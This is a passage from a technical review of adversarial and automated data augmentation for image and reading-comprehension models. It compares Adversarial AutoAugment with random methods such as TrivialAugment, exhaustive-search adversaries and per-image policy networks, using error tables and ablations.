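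In step 3 the target network learns from every copy of an image, whereas Engstrom and colleagues' worst-of-10 search kept only the most damaging one. Even an untrained policy network would therefore supply eight different versions of each image. Zhang and colleagues tried between two and 32 copies. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose quickly up to eight copies and changed little beyond that.

The policy network has little data to learn from. Training on ImageNet lasts 120 epochs, so the network receives 120 updates based on a total of 960 policies.

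To illustrate one update with invented numbers, suppose there are three policies, each with one operation, and the policy network gives each a probability of one third. Normalizing the losses means subtracting their mean, 1.6, and dividing by their standard deviation, 0.37.

| Policy | Average loss | Normalized loss | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1.2 | −1.07 | 0.30 |
| Contrast | 1.5 | −0.27 | 0.32 |
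| Rotation | 2.1 | +1.34 | 0.38 |

The update uses the REINFORCE formula given earlier, averaged over the policies, with the normalized loss in place of $r-b$. If the network has one softmax score per policy and the learning rate is 0.3, each score changes by a tenth of its policy's normalized loss, which gives the probabilities in the last column.

Normalization keeps the updates selective as training proceeds. If all three losses fell to a tenth of their values, the normalized losses and the update would stay the same. But normalization also magnifies chance differences. For example, losses of 1.50, 1.51 and 1.53 come from policies that are almost equally damaging, yet they produce an update about as large as the one above.

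All 20 choices in a full policy receive the same loss. If a policy combines a damaging rotation with a harmless sharpening, the update makes both more probable, and only sampling more policies can show which one raised the loss.

Zhang and colleagues added an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.00001 to keep the policy network from converging too quickly. By the bound derived earlier, this bonus can lower the best attainable reward by at most 0.0005 when the normalized losses are around 1. That is too weak to keep an optimal policy network from concentrating, so any remaining variety must come from incomplete training or from changes in the target network.

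### One policy for all images

The policy network never receives an image, so at best it can find a worst case for the whole dataset, the policy with the highest average loss (−30 degrees in the earlier example with two images). Zhang and colleagues did not test whether their policies reach this worst case. Some later policy networks, such as that of Lee and colleagues, receive each image as input.

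The loss does not reward variety within a policy either. A policy's loss is the average over its five sub-policies, so an ideal attacker would find the most damaging pair of operations and use it in all five.

### Error rates on CIFAR and ImageNet

The table shows test error, so lower is better. Wide-ResNet-28-10, Shake-Shake and PyramidNet are image classifiers, and the baseline trains them with random crops and mirror images. On CIFAR, both learned methods also used Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each image.

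| Dataset and network | Baseline | AutoAugment | Adversarial AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 3.87% | 2.68% | 1.90% |
| CIFAR-10, Shake-Shake (26 2x96d) | 2.86% | 1.99% | 1.85% |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet | 2.67% | 1.48% | 1.36% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 18.80% | 17.09% | 15.49% |
| CIFAR-100, Shake-Shake (26 2x96d) | 17.05% | 14.28% | 14.10% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.69% | 22.37% | 20.60% |
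| ImageNet, ResNet-200 | 21.52% | 20.00% | 18.68% |

Adversarial AutoAugment had the lowest error in every comparison, but on CIFAR its lead over AutoAugment was large only for Wide-ResNet. The number of augmented versions of each training image may explain this. On CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet trained for 200 epochs with eight copies of each image, or 1,600 versions, compared with 200 in the usual procedure. Shake-Shake trained for 600 epochs with eight copies, or 4,800 versions, compared with 1,800 for AutoAugment. The number of versions therefore grew eightfold for Wide-ResNet but less than threefold for Shake-Shake, which may account for much of the difference in gains. The networks also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

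### How much the adversary adds

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet in four ways.

| Training | Copies per image | Test error | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 23.69% | – |
| Standard augmentation | 8 | 22.70% | −0.99 |
| Random policies | 8 | 21.68% | −1.02 |
| Learned policies | 8 | 20.60% | −1.08 |

About two of the three percentage points of improvement came without an adversary. The baseline lowered its learning rate in steps while the other three runs used a smooth cosine schedule, so some of the first 0.99 points may come from the schedule instead of the copies.

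The last step is the best evidence for the policy network, since both runs used eight copies and the same schedule, but it does not show why the learned policies helped. Their transformations became stronger during training, while the random policies presumably stayed at the same average strength. Random policies that grew stronger on a fixed schedule might have produced some of the same gain, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

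Results on CIFAR cast more doubt on the policy network's contribution. Müller and Hutter (2021), in *TrivialAugment*, proposed a method that learns no augmentation policy and instead applies one random operation at a random strength to each image. They recreated Zhang and colleagues' setup with eight copies per image and compared their own method's accuracy with the published figures.

| Dataset and network | Adversarial AutoAugment | TrivialAugment, 8 copies |
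|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 98.10% | 98.04% |
| CIFAR-10, Shake-Shake | 98.15% | 98.12% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 84.51% | 84.62% |
| CIFAR-100, Shake-Shake | 85.90% | 86.02% |

All four differences are within the experiments' margins of error. Using a single copy, TrivialAugment reached 97.46% on CIFAR-10 with Wide-ResNet, so the other seven copies added 0.58 points. The copies could therefore account for most of Adversarial AutoAugment's 0.78-point lead over AutoAugment on that network.

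This does not contradict the ImageNet ablation, because Müller and Hutter ran their eight-copy comparison only on CIFAR. The two random baselines also differ, since TrivialAugment drew from a wider range of strengths and applied one operation per image, while Zhang and colleagues' policies apply two operations of moderate strength. A more suitable random baseline might have closed part of the one-point gap on ImageNet, but nobody could check this directly with the original system because its code was unavailable.

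How transformations are randomized matters. When Cubuk and colleagues replaced AutoAugment's learned policy with random ones, the average error on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.6% to 3.1%, the same as with Cutout alone. TrivialAugment, which also chooses transformations at random, had an error of 2.54% with the same type of network and one copy per image. Each classifier in Cubuk and colleagues' test trained with a single random policy, so it saw only a small selection of the possible transformations, while TrivialAugment draws anew from the whole range for every image. Broad coverage may therefore have reduced error about as much as AutoAugment's search did.

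### Cost and transfer

The policy network adds almost no computation. The cost comes from the eight copies, as the estimates for ResNet-50 on ImageNet show.

| Method | Search, GPU hours | Training, GPU hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 15,000 | 160 | 15,160 |
| Adversarial AutoAugment | about 0 | 1,280 | 1,280 |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a twelvefold reduction in compute, which is correct for a single network. But a developer can reuse an AutoAugment policy, and each further network then takes 160 GPU hours, compared with 1,280 for Adversarial AutoAugment. At these rates, AutoAugment takes less compute in total from the fourteenth network onwards. TrivialAugment needs no search, and with eight copies it would take about as much compute as Adversarial AutoAugment.

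Reusing the adversarial policies also avoids the extra training computation, but it works less well. Zhang and colleagues recorded the policies as they changed during a ResNet-50 run on ImageNet and used them to train other networks.

| Network and dataset | AutoAugment | Transferred policies | Own policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 2.68% | 2.45% | 1.90% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 17.09% | 16.48% | 15.49% |
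| ResNet-200, ImageNet | 20.00% | 19.05% | 18.68% |

The error rose by only 0.37 points when the policies were applied to another network on the same dataset, which suggests that they mostly capture what is hard for ImageNet classifiers in general. Performance dropped more when the policies were transferred across datasets. However, Zhang and colleagues say that they trained these networks "regularly", a word they also use for training with one copy per image. If they did so here, using one copy instead of eight explains part of the difference.

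*A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) studies images altered to make them useless for training. An augmentation policy found by gradient search restored more accuracy on CIFAR-10 than one found by random search with the same budget and range of policies. Here too, the policy's benefit depended on how similar the search data were to the training data.

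### The limit on magnitudes

Zhang and colleagues restricted all operations to moderate magnitudes so that training would converge. Suzuki (2022) explains in *TeachAugment* that adversarial augmentation needs a limit like this because the attacker can always raise the loss by destroying the image, for example by blacking it out or turning it into noise. Milder operations can do the same at high settings. Yang, Sinnott and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification*, give the example of a vertical shift large enough to push the object out of the picture.

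AutoAugment's reward discourages such policies automatically. In Adversarial AutoAugment, a person has to rule them out in advance by limiting the range of transformations, and too narrow a range excludes some useful ones.

The two rewards led to different policies. On CIFAR-10, AutoAugment mostly chose colour operations, while Adversarial AutoAugment chose more rotations and shifts. The magnitudes of its operations also grew during training, although small ones remained common at the end. Zhang and colleagues take these small magnitudes as a sign that their method does not push every operation to its limit. They could also mean that the policy network had not finished learning, since it was updated only once per epoch.

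### Adversarial transformations with an accuracy reward

Some methods with "adversarial" in their name do not reward the policy for causing errors. Maharana and Bansal (2020), in *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, used transformations that mislead a language model answering questions about a passage. These transformations insert distracting sentences into the passage or reword the question. For a question about which country Normandy is in, a distractor might place D-Day in Sri Lanka.

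On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, adding two distractors lowered the model's F1 score (a measure of overlap between its answer and the correct one) from 81.2 to 45.3, and rewording the questions lowered it to 43.7. Training on an equal mix of all the transformations raised the score with two distractors to 79.4 but lowered the score on unaltered questions to 78.8.

Maharana and Bansal therefore searched for a better mix. The reward was the trained model's F1 score on a held-out development set, so the search, like AutoAugment, favours transformations that help the model. They tried a recurrent network trained by REINFORCE and a Bayesian search, which uses a statistical model of how the score depends on the mix to decide what to try next. The Bayesian search needed about a tenth as much computation.

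The table gives F1 scores on test data. In the last two columns, the model was trained on SQuAD and tested on questions about news articles (NewsQA) or web pages (TriviaQA). The reward came from a development set of the same kind as the test data.

| Training | SQuAD | SQuAD to NewsQA | SQuAD to TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformations | 80.64 | 44.95 | 36.01 |
| Equal mix | 78.42 | 46.30 | 37.83 |
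| Mix found by REINFORCE | 81.06 | 46.82 | 37.88 |
| Mix found by Bayesian search | 80.88 | 48.95 | 40.99 |

Here a random mix of transformations was clearly worse than a learned one, and on SQuAD it was worse than using none. A search that rewarded high loss would probably have produced a different mix. Rewording the question was the most damaging of the six basic transformations on SQuAD, yet the policy found for NewsQA never used it, while the one found for TriviaQA gave it a probability of 0.83. So a very damaging transformation is not always useful for training, even when people can still answer most of the altered questions. In a manual check of 96 altered examples, a person chose the right answer for 85.6%.

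### Automated augmentation in 2025 and 2026

Simple random methods have become the standard baseline in image classification. *RandAugment* (2019) matched or beat earlier learned policies with only two settings to tune, the number of operations and the strength they share. Xiao, Yu and Yu observe in *Sample-aware RandAugment* (2025) that practitioners prefer methods without a search because they are easy to adopt.

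Their own method adapts to each image without an attacker network. It transforms half of each batch at random. For the other half, it makes the transformation stronger the more confidently the target network classifies the original image. With eight copies per image, it reached 98.34% on CIFAR-10 with Wide-ResNet, against a published 98.10% for Adversarial AutoAugment. But adapting to the image contributed little. On CIFAR-100 with one copy, accuracy was 84.64% with the best setting and 84.44% when every image in the second half received the maximum strength.

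*Ctrl-A* (Christensen, Bench and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the strength of each operation during training, but not to maximize the loss. It measures how much each operation reduces accuracy on held-out images, then sets the strengths so that the training loss stays at about twice the validation loss. This takes about 10% more time than TrivialAugment.

In Christensen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, *Ctrl-A* and TrivialAugment were almost equal under the usual training procedure, at 97.53% and 97.60%. After the researchers removed Cutout, extended training from 200 to 500 epochs and changed a few other settings, *Ctrl-A* led by 98.20% to 97.89%. They conclude that Cutout and the short training time had hidden the difference. Müller and Hutter's comparison with Adversarial AutoAugment followed a procedure similar to the usual one, so it could also have hidden a small advantage of learned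 policies.

Language models can now write the transformations. In *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) used two language models to write short image-processing programs, which are not limited to a fixed list of operations. After 20 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, the best program gave 88.8% accuracy, compared with 81.2% for the best of 6,000 random combinations of standard operations and 80.4% for TrivialAugment. The comparison with TrivialAugment is tilted towards the language models, because Shrestha and colleagues retrained up to ten programs from each generator and reported the best, but ran TrivialAugment once. Twenty epochs is also short for strong random augmentation, which slows learning at first.

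The same experiments show that early results can mislead a search. After one epoch on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 46.7% with TrivialAugment and 58.3% without augmentation. After 20 epochs, TrivialAugment was ahead, 80.4% to 76.6%. Among the candidates that Shrestha and colleagues retrained, the correlation between one-epoch and 20-epoch accuracy was 0.76 on SVHN but close to zero on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a ResNet. Adversarial AutoAugment also updates its policy from one epoch of results, but its reward measures how hard a policy is at that point in training and doesn't include final accuracy.

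## Checking the learned policy against exhaustive search

The policy network in Adversarial AutoAugment draws from about $10^{22}$ policies. Nobody can test them all, so the benchmark results don't show how close the network comes to finding the most damaging one. *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations* (Blaas, Suau and colleagues, 2022) compared random augmentation with an optimal adversarial approach.

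Exhaustive search can find the worst-case policy if the set of policies is small enough. After each epoch, the training program measures the target network's loss on the whole training set under each policy, then trains the network on data transformed by the policy with the highest loss.

An adversary that uses exhaustive search has no weights to train, so it cannot be undertrained or get stuck at a local maximum. It always finds the policy in its set that does the most damage across the whole dataset. If Adversarial AutoAugment succeeds because it finds damaging policies, an exact search for the most damaging one should do at least as well.

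### Random choice against an optimal adversary

According to Blaas and colleagues, Adversarial AutoAugment was the only learned method that had outperformed RandAugment. They found that random augmentation was still competitive with the optimal adversary. This suggests that finding the hardest policies brings little advantage over random choice, though not that those policies harm training. Adversarial AutoAugment's success may therefore depend on something other than how damaging its policies are.

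Exhaustive search is practical only in a very small space. For example, 15 image operations at five magnitudes make 75 combinations, and testing them all on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take 3.75 million forward passes per epoch. Sequences of two operations would raise this to 5,625 combinations and 281 million passes.

The search is also exact only when it is run. At the usual batch size of 128, the target network's weights are updated about 390 times before the next search. The network may adapt to the chosen policy early in the epoch and lose some of its resistance to the others. In the earlier example with two images, a rotation of −30 degrees has the highest average loss, followed by +30 degrees. An exact adversary could choose −30 degrees for one epoch, +30 degrees for the next, and then −30 degrees again. A random attacker mixes the two throughout, so the network is less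 likely to lose resistance to either.

### What the policy network chose

On CIFAR-10, the policy network's choices shifted only gradually, whereas an attacker that reliably finds the most damaging policy should, in theory, concentrate on it. Over time, the network chose vertical shifts, rotation, posterizing and sample pairing (which blends two images) more often. It also chose large magnitudes more often, but small magnitudes still made up a considerable share of its choices until the end.

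Severe mode collapse would have put most of the probability on a few choices. The gradual shift suggests instead that the policy network was still moving from random choice towards the worst case when training ended. Incomplete training is a better explanation than a deliberate balance between damage and variety, because Zhang and colleagues' entropy bonus was far too weak to keep the choices spread out.

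The training procedure makes this plausible. Each epoch, the policy network draws eight policies of ten operations each, 80 in total. There are 16 possible operations and ten magnitudes, which give 160 combinations, so if the network chose uniformly, a given combination would come up about once every two epochs. The exact search tests every combination in its space every epoch.

When a damaging operation comes up, its effect is hard to detect. Each image receives only one of a policy's five sub-policies. If an operation raises the loss by 0.5 on the images it transforms, it raises the policy's average loss by about 0.1, unless it appears in several sub-policies. The other nine operations vary at the same time and can easily hide a difference of that size.

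The updates are small as well. Zhang and colleagues trained the policy network with Adam at a learning rate of 0.00035, and Adam typically changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate per update. Over 600 updates, a weight could move by about 0.2 if every update pointed the same way, and by much less if noise kept reversing the direction. This makes a slow start likely, although concentration is still possible because the network's 100 hidden units can act together on each choice.

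### Limits of the histograms

Zhang and colleagues' evidence about these choices comes from histograms of policies learned with PyramidNet over 600 epochs. Wide-ResNet trained for only 200 epochs, so its policy network received a third as many updates and may have concentrated even less on particular choices. The target network could also matter, because if PyramidNet's losses differed little between policies, training gave the policy network little signal to favor any of them.

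The share of small magnitudes is also hard to interpret because some operations, such as inverting the colours, have no adjustable strength. The magnitude chosen for these operations does not affect the loss, so training does not push the policy network towards large values for them.

Histograms of single operations can also hide concentration. A policy network that had collapsed to a single policy could still look varied, because that policy's ten places could hold ten different operations, each with a 10% share. The gradual shifts make complete collapse unlikely, since a network stuck on one policy would show no change from epoch to epoch. Partial collapse remains possible, because the histograms do not show which operations occur together.

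A more direct test would compare the losses that the policy network and the exact search reach on the same target network with the same set of policies. If many policies were almost equally damaging, the policy network could choose nearly at random and still reach a loss close to that of the exact search. The histograms alone cannot rule this out.

### Why the hardest policy may not be the best

An exact adversary is likely to choose policies that are strong and narrow, and either property could limit their benefit. Müller and Hutter tested strength separately by applying one operation, chosen uniformly at random, to each image and changing only the strengths available, on a scale from 0 to 30. The table shows the accuracy of Wide-ResNet-28-10.

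| Available strengths | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 only | 97.45% | 82.98% | 98.16% |
| 0 and 30 | 97.51% | 83.46% | 98.02% |
| 0, 15 and 30 | 97.46% | 83.43% | 98.04% |
| All 31 | 97.46% | 83.54% | 98.05% |

On CIFAR-10, using the top strength every time cost nothing, so a preference for high magnitudes need not do any harm by itself.

On CIFAR-100, always using maximum strength reduced accuracy by about half a point, and adding the option of strength 0 recovered most of that. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, maximum strength gave the best result. Müller and Hutter suggest that even drastic colour changes usually leave a valid house number, since many of the images show a number in one colour on a plain background. The best strength therefore depends on the dataset, and an attacker that receives only the training loss has no information about which strength is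 best.

Using a smaller set of transformations does not by itself seem to do serious harm. Müller and Hutter removed operations at random from a list of 14 and trained a smaller Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with the rest. Accuracy fell slowly, and removing four operations lowered it only a little. But results varied more as the list got shorter, probably because it mattered more which operations remained.

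An exact adversary picks the few operations with the highest loss rather than a random few, and its picks may include operations that are damaging without being useful. In another experiment, Müller and Hutter added blurring, smoothing, and horizontal and vertical flips to AutoAugment's list. Accuracy under uniform choice fell from 97.47% to 97.24% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.04% to 97.63% on SVHN. They single out the vertical flip as unlikely to help in many classification tasks.

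Choosing operations at random limits the harm from a useless one. With 15 operations, a random attacker applies it to only about 7% of the images. An attacker that maximizes the loss may apply it to every image for a whole epoch, and choose it again later if the target network has not learned to handle it. This may be one reason random augmentation was competitive with the optimal adversary in Blaas and colleagues' experiments.

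### Curricula as an alternative explanation

If the policy network is a poor maximizer, something else must explain its good results. Blaas and colleagues conjecture that its random choices create a mild curriculum, a training schedule that moves from easier examples to harder ones. Early in training, a near-uniform policy network supplies many mild transformations. As it slowly learns, strong ones become more common, but mild ones never disappear. The exact adversary lacks this gradual start because it can select the strongest transformation after the first epoch.

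The gradual growth in magnitudes fits this account, and one of the transfer experiments also offers some support. Zhang and colleagues applied the policies from their ResNet-50 run on ImageNet to ResNet-50-D, a slightly modified version. The error was 20.20%, compared with 20.00% when ResNet-50-D trained with its own policy network, so tailoring the policies to the target network's current state apparently matters little.

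But a fixed mixture of transformations could explain the same result. Blaas and colleagues also compared random augmentation with simple curricula, and random augmentation remained competitive. If deliberately increasing the difficulty gives no clear advantage, a milder, accidental increase is unlikely to explain the policy network's success. Müller and Hutter's experiments support this doubt. Their random method has no schedule, yet it matched Adversarial AutoAugment on CIFAR when both used eight copies of each image. This is the closest experiment to a replication of Blaas and colleagues' finding, although it tests random choice rather than the exact adversary.

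To separate the explanations, one could record the policies from a full run, shuffle their order, and train a new network on them. The shuffled policies would contain the same transformations in the same proportions, so accuracy would fall if the order mattered and stay the same if the mixture was enough.

### Where the result may not apply

Adversarial AutoAugment trains on eight policies per batch. If the policy network has learned very little, these eight together contain almost all 16 operations. An exact search could also supply the eight hardest policies, but these might all be strong versions of the same few operations. Adding policies would then increase variety less than it does under random choice, so the comparison between exact search and random choice could depend on the number of policies per batch.

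Zhang and colleagues' own ablation also suggests that adversarial choice can help. On ImageNet, with eight copies in both cases, their learned policies had an error about one point lower than random ones. Accuracy might rise at first as the policies get harder, then fall as they approach the worst case. A policy network that moves only part of the way towards the worst case could then train a more accurate model than either random choice or an exact attacker. The ImageNet result is compatible with this pattern, but a single comparison cannot establish it.

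An exhaustive search for one policy also differs from the inner maximization, which requires the worst transformation of each image. In the two-image example, a per-example adversary would turn the images in opposite directions, so it would be both stronger and more varied. Per-example worst cases may have an advantage over random choice even if the single hardest policy has none.

### Worst cases of natural variation

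*Model-based* robust training applies the inner maximization to each image separately, and to changes such as snow, fog and poor lighting. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) start with what they call a model of natural variation, a function $G(x,\phi)$ that takes an image and some parameters and outputs the same scene under different conditions. A developer can write this function directly for rotation or scaling. For weather, they train a generative network on unlabelled images, because no formula adds realistic snow to a photograph. The training problem is the one given at the start, but with $G(x,\phi)$ in place of $T(x;\phi)$.

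The generative network creates the transformation but does not choose its parameters, so it is not a learned attacker. Robey and colleagues propose three ways of choosing them:

- Model-based robust training (MRT) draws $k$ random settings for each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.
- Model-based adversarial training (MAT) improves a setting by gradient steps, much like PGD.
- Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws $k$ random settings and trains on all of them.

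MRT gives damaging settings more weight than MDA does. Suppose one setting in ten causes a high loss and $k$ is 10. MDA trains on all ten draws, so on average a tenth of its transformed images are damaging. MRT trains only on the worst draw, and the chance that at least one of the ten is damaging is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. MRT therefore trains on fewer examples, but most of them are hard. Adversarial AutoAugment is like MDA in training on every copy it makes, eight in total, but its policy network makes damaging ones somewhat more likely.

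Robey and colleagues tested these methods on twelve datasets. In one set of tests, they trained networks on ImageNet and tested them on parts of ImageNet-C, a version with weather effects, blur and other corruptions. Accuracy was up to 30 percentage points higher than with baseline methods, which included ordinary training, data augmentation and adversarial training on pixel changes.

Most of this evidence concerns the choice of $\Phi$, the set of allowed changes. Adversarial training on pixels also maximizes the loss, but small pixel changes look nothing like snow, and its networks did significantly worse under natural variation. A better search over pixel changes would not have fixed that. All three model-based methods benefit from realistic transformations, including MDA, which does not maximize the loss. The 30-point gain therefore supports learning how conditions vary much more strongly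 than it supports searching for the worst conditions. Robey and colleagues also found that better models of the variation made networks more robust.

A developer can also choose an objective between the average and the maximum. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a thesis that includes the model-based methods, develops probabilistic robustness, which requires a network to withstand most perturbations instead of every one. In practice, training can minimize the average loss over the worst fraction of perturbations. For image A in the earlier example, the three rotations have losses of 4, 1 and 0.5. Their average is 1.83 and their maximum is 4, while the average of the worst two is 2.5. Changing the fraction moves the objective smoothly between random augmentation and adversarial training. Averaging over several damaging transformations also keeps training from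 depending on a single maximizer.

### When harder examples help

Harder examples have helped most when the test searched for failures. Engstrom and colleagues' results for rotations and shifts and Ruan and colleagues' results for camera viewpoints fit this pattern, and both groups chose transformations separately for each image or object. Blaas and colleagues studied how well classifiers generalize, and rare failures under strong transformations barely affect results on ordinary test photographs. Their finding therefore does not contradict the earlier ones, and an optimal adversary might compare better with random augmentation under a worst-case test.

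Harder augmentations do not always improve accuracy, even under attack. *Data augmentation alone can improve adversarial training* (2023) examined ordinary augmentations used alongside adversarial training on pixel changes, and distinguished an augmentation's hardness from its diversity. More diversity generally improved both robust accuracy and accuracy on unaltered images. Increasing hardness improved robust accuracy at the expense of accuracy on unaltered images, but past a limit both declined. A loss-maximizing attacker increases hardness and, as the theory predicts, tends to reduce diversity.

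The amount of training data also matters. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (2023) studies changes large enough for a person to notice, which include most rotations and colour shifts. It proves that adversarial training on a small dataset can lower even the robust accuracy of a linear classifier with many input dimensions, although it helps when there is enough data. The proof assumes noiseless data, so mislabelled examples cannot be the cause. The same effect appeared on standard image datasets. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000, so a shortage of data might be one reason why Adversarial AutoAugment beat random policies on ImageNet but only matched Müller and Hutter's random method on CIFAR. This is speculative, because both comparisons measured ordinary rather than robust accuracy.

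The amount of transformation an image needs may also depend on how difficult it already is. *SapAugment* (2021), a method from Apple, is based on the hypothesis that a training example with a high loss already provides a strong signal and should receive mild augmentation or none. A per-example adversary does the opposite when it gives a difficult image the most damaging transformation available. An attacker with one policy for the whole dataset can do neither, because it treats difficult and easy images alike.

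## Reinforcement-learned policies that adapt to each image

When images have different worst cases, like images A and B in the earlier example, a shared policy cannot reach the highest possible loss. A policy network that receives the image could get closer to it by learning to tell the two apart. It could also apply strong distortions only to images that stay recognizable under them. In *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances*, Miao, Rainforth and colleagues (2022) pursued a similar idea without an adversary. They argued that the changes an input can undergo without losing its meaning often depend on the input, and accuracy improved when a network chose the transformation parameters for each input.

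The clearest test of whether an attacker adapts to each image would be to train it twice, once with the images and once with a blank input, and compare both versions with a per-example search. Lee and colleagues did not run this test in their June 2026 study of garlic seedlings, but their ablations give indirect evidence.

### A policy network for garlic seedlings

The detector has to find seedlings in photographs taken by a vehicle in the field, where glare washes out some plants and shadows hide others. Lee and colleagues collected 561 photographs showing 55,516 seedlings and cut them into 2,234 smaller images. The darkest 10% and the brightest 10% became the test set, so the detector trained only on images with moderate lighting.

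The policy network is a ResNet-18 with four output heads. Each head gives a probability to every option in its group, and the training program draws one option per group:

- **Light:** 74 options, including brightness, contrast and hue at ten strengths each
- **Texture:** eight options, mostly types of blur and noise
- **Dropout:** erasing a patch, pixelating, elastic distortion or no change
- **Region:** the whole image, or only its over-exposed, under-exposed or normally exposed parts

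This makes 9,472 combinations. The network could, for example, darken only the shadows in one photograph and brighten only the glare in another.

The reward for a transformed image $x'$ is

$$R=L_{\text{det}}(x')-\beta\,\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x')\big)$$

where $L_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's loss. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. With $\beta=10$, the value that worked best, a drop in similarity from 0.9 to 0.8 pays off only if it raises the loss by more than 1.

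The program draws ten combinations for each image and updates the network by REINFORCE. It replaces the raw reward with the normalized advantage $(R-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ten rewards for that image. Normalizing within an image favours the transformations hardest for that image, as a per-example search would, whereas Zhang and colleagues' normalization favoured policies that were hard on average. Normalizing within an image also prevents a dark photograph, on which every loss may be high, from dominating the updates.

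The detector trains at every step on both the original and the transformed images. Every six steps, the program freezes the detector and updates the policy network once. Adversarial AutoAugment updates its policy network only once per epoch, so lag should be a smaller problem here. Training took 3.06 hours, compared with 0.78 hours for the detector alone.

### Damage and distortion in the garlic ablation

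Lee and colleagues report average precision, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of seedlings found. It rose from 90.7% without augmentation to 91.6% with their method. The best competing method, which learns features that are less sensitive to lighting, reached 91.4%. On a second test set, with equal numbers of dark, medium and bright images, the score rose from 91.2% to 91.8%. Precision in locating gaps where seedlings were missing from the rows also rose, from 70.2% to 75.0% on the main test set. Lee and colleagues did not compare their method with RandAugment, TrivialAugment or any learned policy that ignores the image.

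The ablation shows how much each part of the reward contributed.

| Training | Average precision |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | 90.7% |
| Policy network, random reward | 90.9% |
| Detection loss as reward | 91.0% |
| Detection loss with a pixel-difference penalty | 91.1% |
| Detection loss with the SSIM penalty | 91.6% |

With a random reward, the updates have no consistent direction, so this version is a rough control for random augmentation. Rewarding damage improved on it by only 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, since the table gives no spread across repeated runs. The SSIM penalty added 0.6 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that making images harder is not enough and that the transformations must also preserve structure. However, they did not test the SSIM penalty without the detection loss, and mild random transformations might have produced much of the same gain, so the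 value of the adversarial part remains uncertain. Removing the advantage normalization lowered the score by 0.2 points.

The policy network also varied its choices little between images. Up to the best epoch, it chose the whole image as the region 96.5% of the time, brightness 87.5%, pixelating 89.2% and motion blur 75.6%. At least 49% of the transformed images must therefore have received all four, compared with about 0.1% under uniform choice, though the strength of the brightness change may still have varied. Lee and colleagues saw no collapse during training, but the choices were strongly concentrated. The same combination could be the worst for most images, in which case giving the network the image would help little. The network could also have converged early on a combination that was merely good enough.

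An exhaustive search could settle this, because the set of transformations is small. At the reported speed of 19.8 milliseconds per image, testing all 9,472 combinations on 100 images would take about five hours. Lee and colleagues measured final accuracy and how often the network chose each operation, but they did not compare the network's choices with the results of such a search.

### Vulnerability, affinity and diversity

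*AROID* (Li, Qiu and Spratling, 2024), first released in 2023, gives clearer evidence about concentration because it rewards hardness and coverage separately. Its learned policy network receives each image and chooses a flip, a crop, a colour or shape change, and a patch to erase. PGD then searches for adversarial pixel changes for each augmented image, and the target network trains on the result.

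Let $\hat{x}$ be the augmented image and $\rho(\hat{x})$ the same image after the pixel attack. *Vulnerability* is the amount by which the attack raises the target network's loss:

$$V=L(\theta,\rho(\hat{x}),y)-L(\theta,\hat{x},y)$$

*Affinity* is the amount by which the augmentation alone raises the loss of a second network, with fixed weights $\theta_0$, that was trained without augmentation:

$$A=L(\theta_0,\hat{x},y)-L(\theta_0,x,y)$$

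A high affinity, despite the name, means that the augmented image is far from ordinary images. The policy network is rewarded with $V-\kappa A$, where $\kappa$ sets how strongly affinity counts against an augmentation. An image with its object erased would have a high affinity, however vulnerable it was.

*Diversity* is a penalty on probabilities outside a chosen range:

$$D=\frac{1}{C}\Big[-\sum_{p_i<l}\log p_i+\sum_{p_j>u}\log p_j\Big]$$

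where $C$ is the number of options outside the limits $l$ and $u$. In the main experiments with convolutional networks, the limits were 0.9 and 4 times the average probability. For the 16 cropping options, the penalty therefore applies below 5.6% and above 25%.

This penalty can raise the probability of an option that the network almost never picks. The derivative of $-\log p$ with respect to the option's score is $-(1-p)$, which approaches $-1$ as $p$ approaches zero. By contrast, REINFORCE updates almost vanish for such options, as shown earlier, and so does the gradient of an entropy bonus.

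Li and colleagues removed each part in turn while training a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

| Augmentation | No attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips and crops | 82.50% | 48.21% |
| Uniform choice from all options | 81.00% | 49.18% |
| Learned, full objective | 84.68% | 50.57% |
| Learned, without vulnerability | 83.50% | 49.95% |
| Learned, without affinity | 82.03% | 49.41% |
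| Learned, without diversity | 73.88% | 22.47% |

The policy network kept more than half of its advantage over uniform choice when the vulnerability term, which rewards it for damage, was removed. Only 0.23 points of the advantage remained without the affinity term, which limits the damage. Similarly, in the garlic study, limiting distortion mattered more than increasing the loss.

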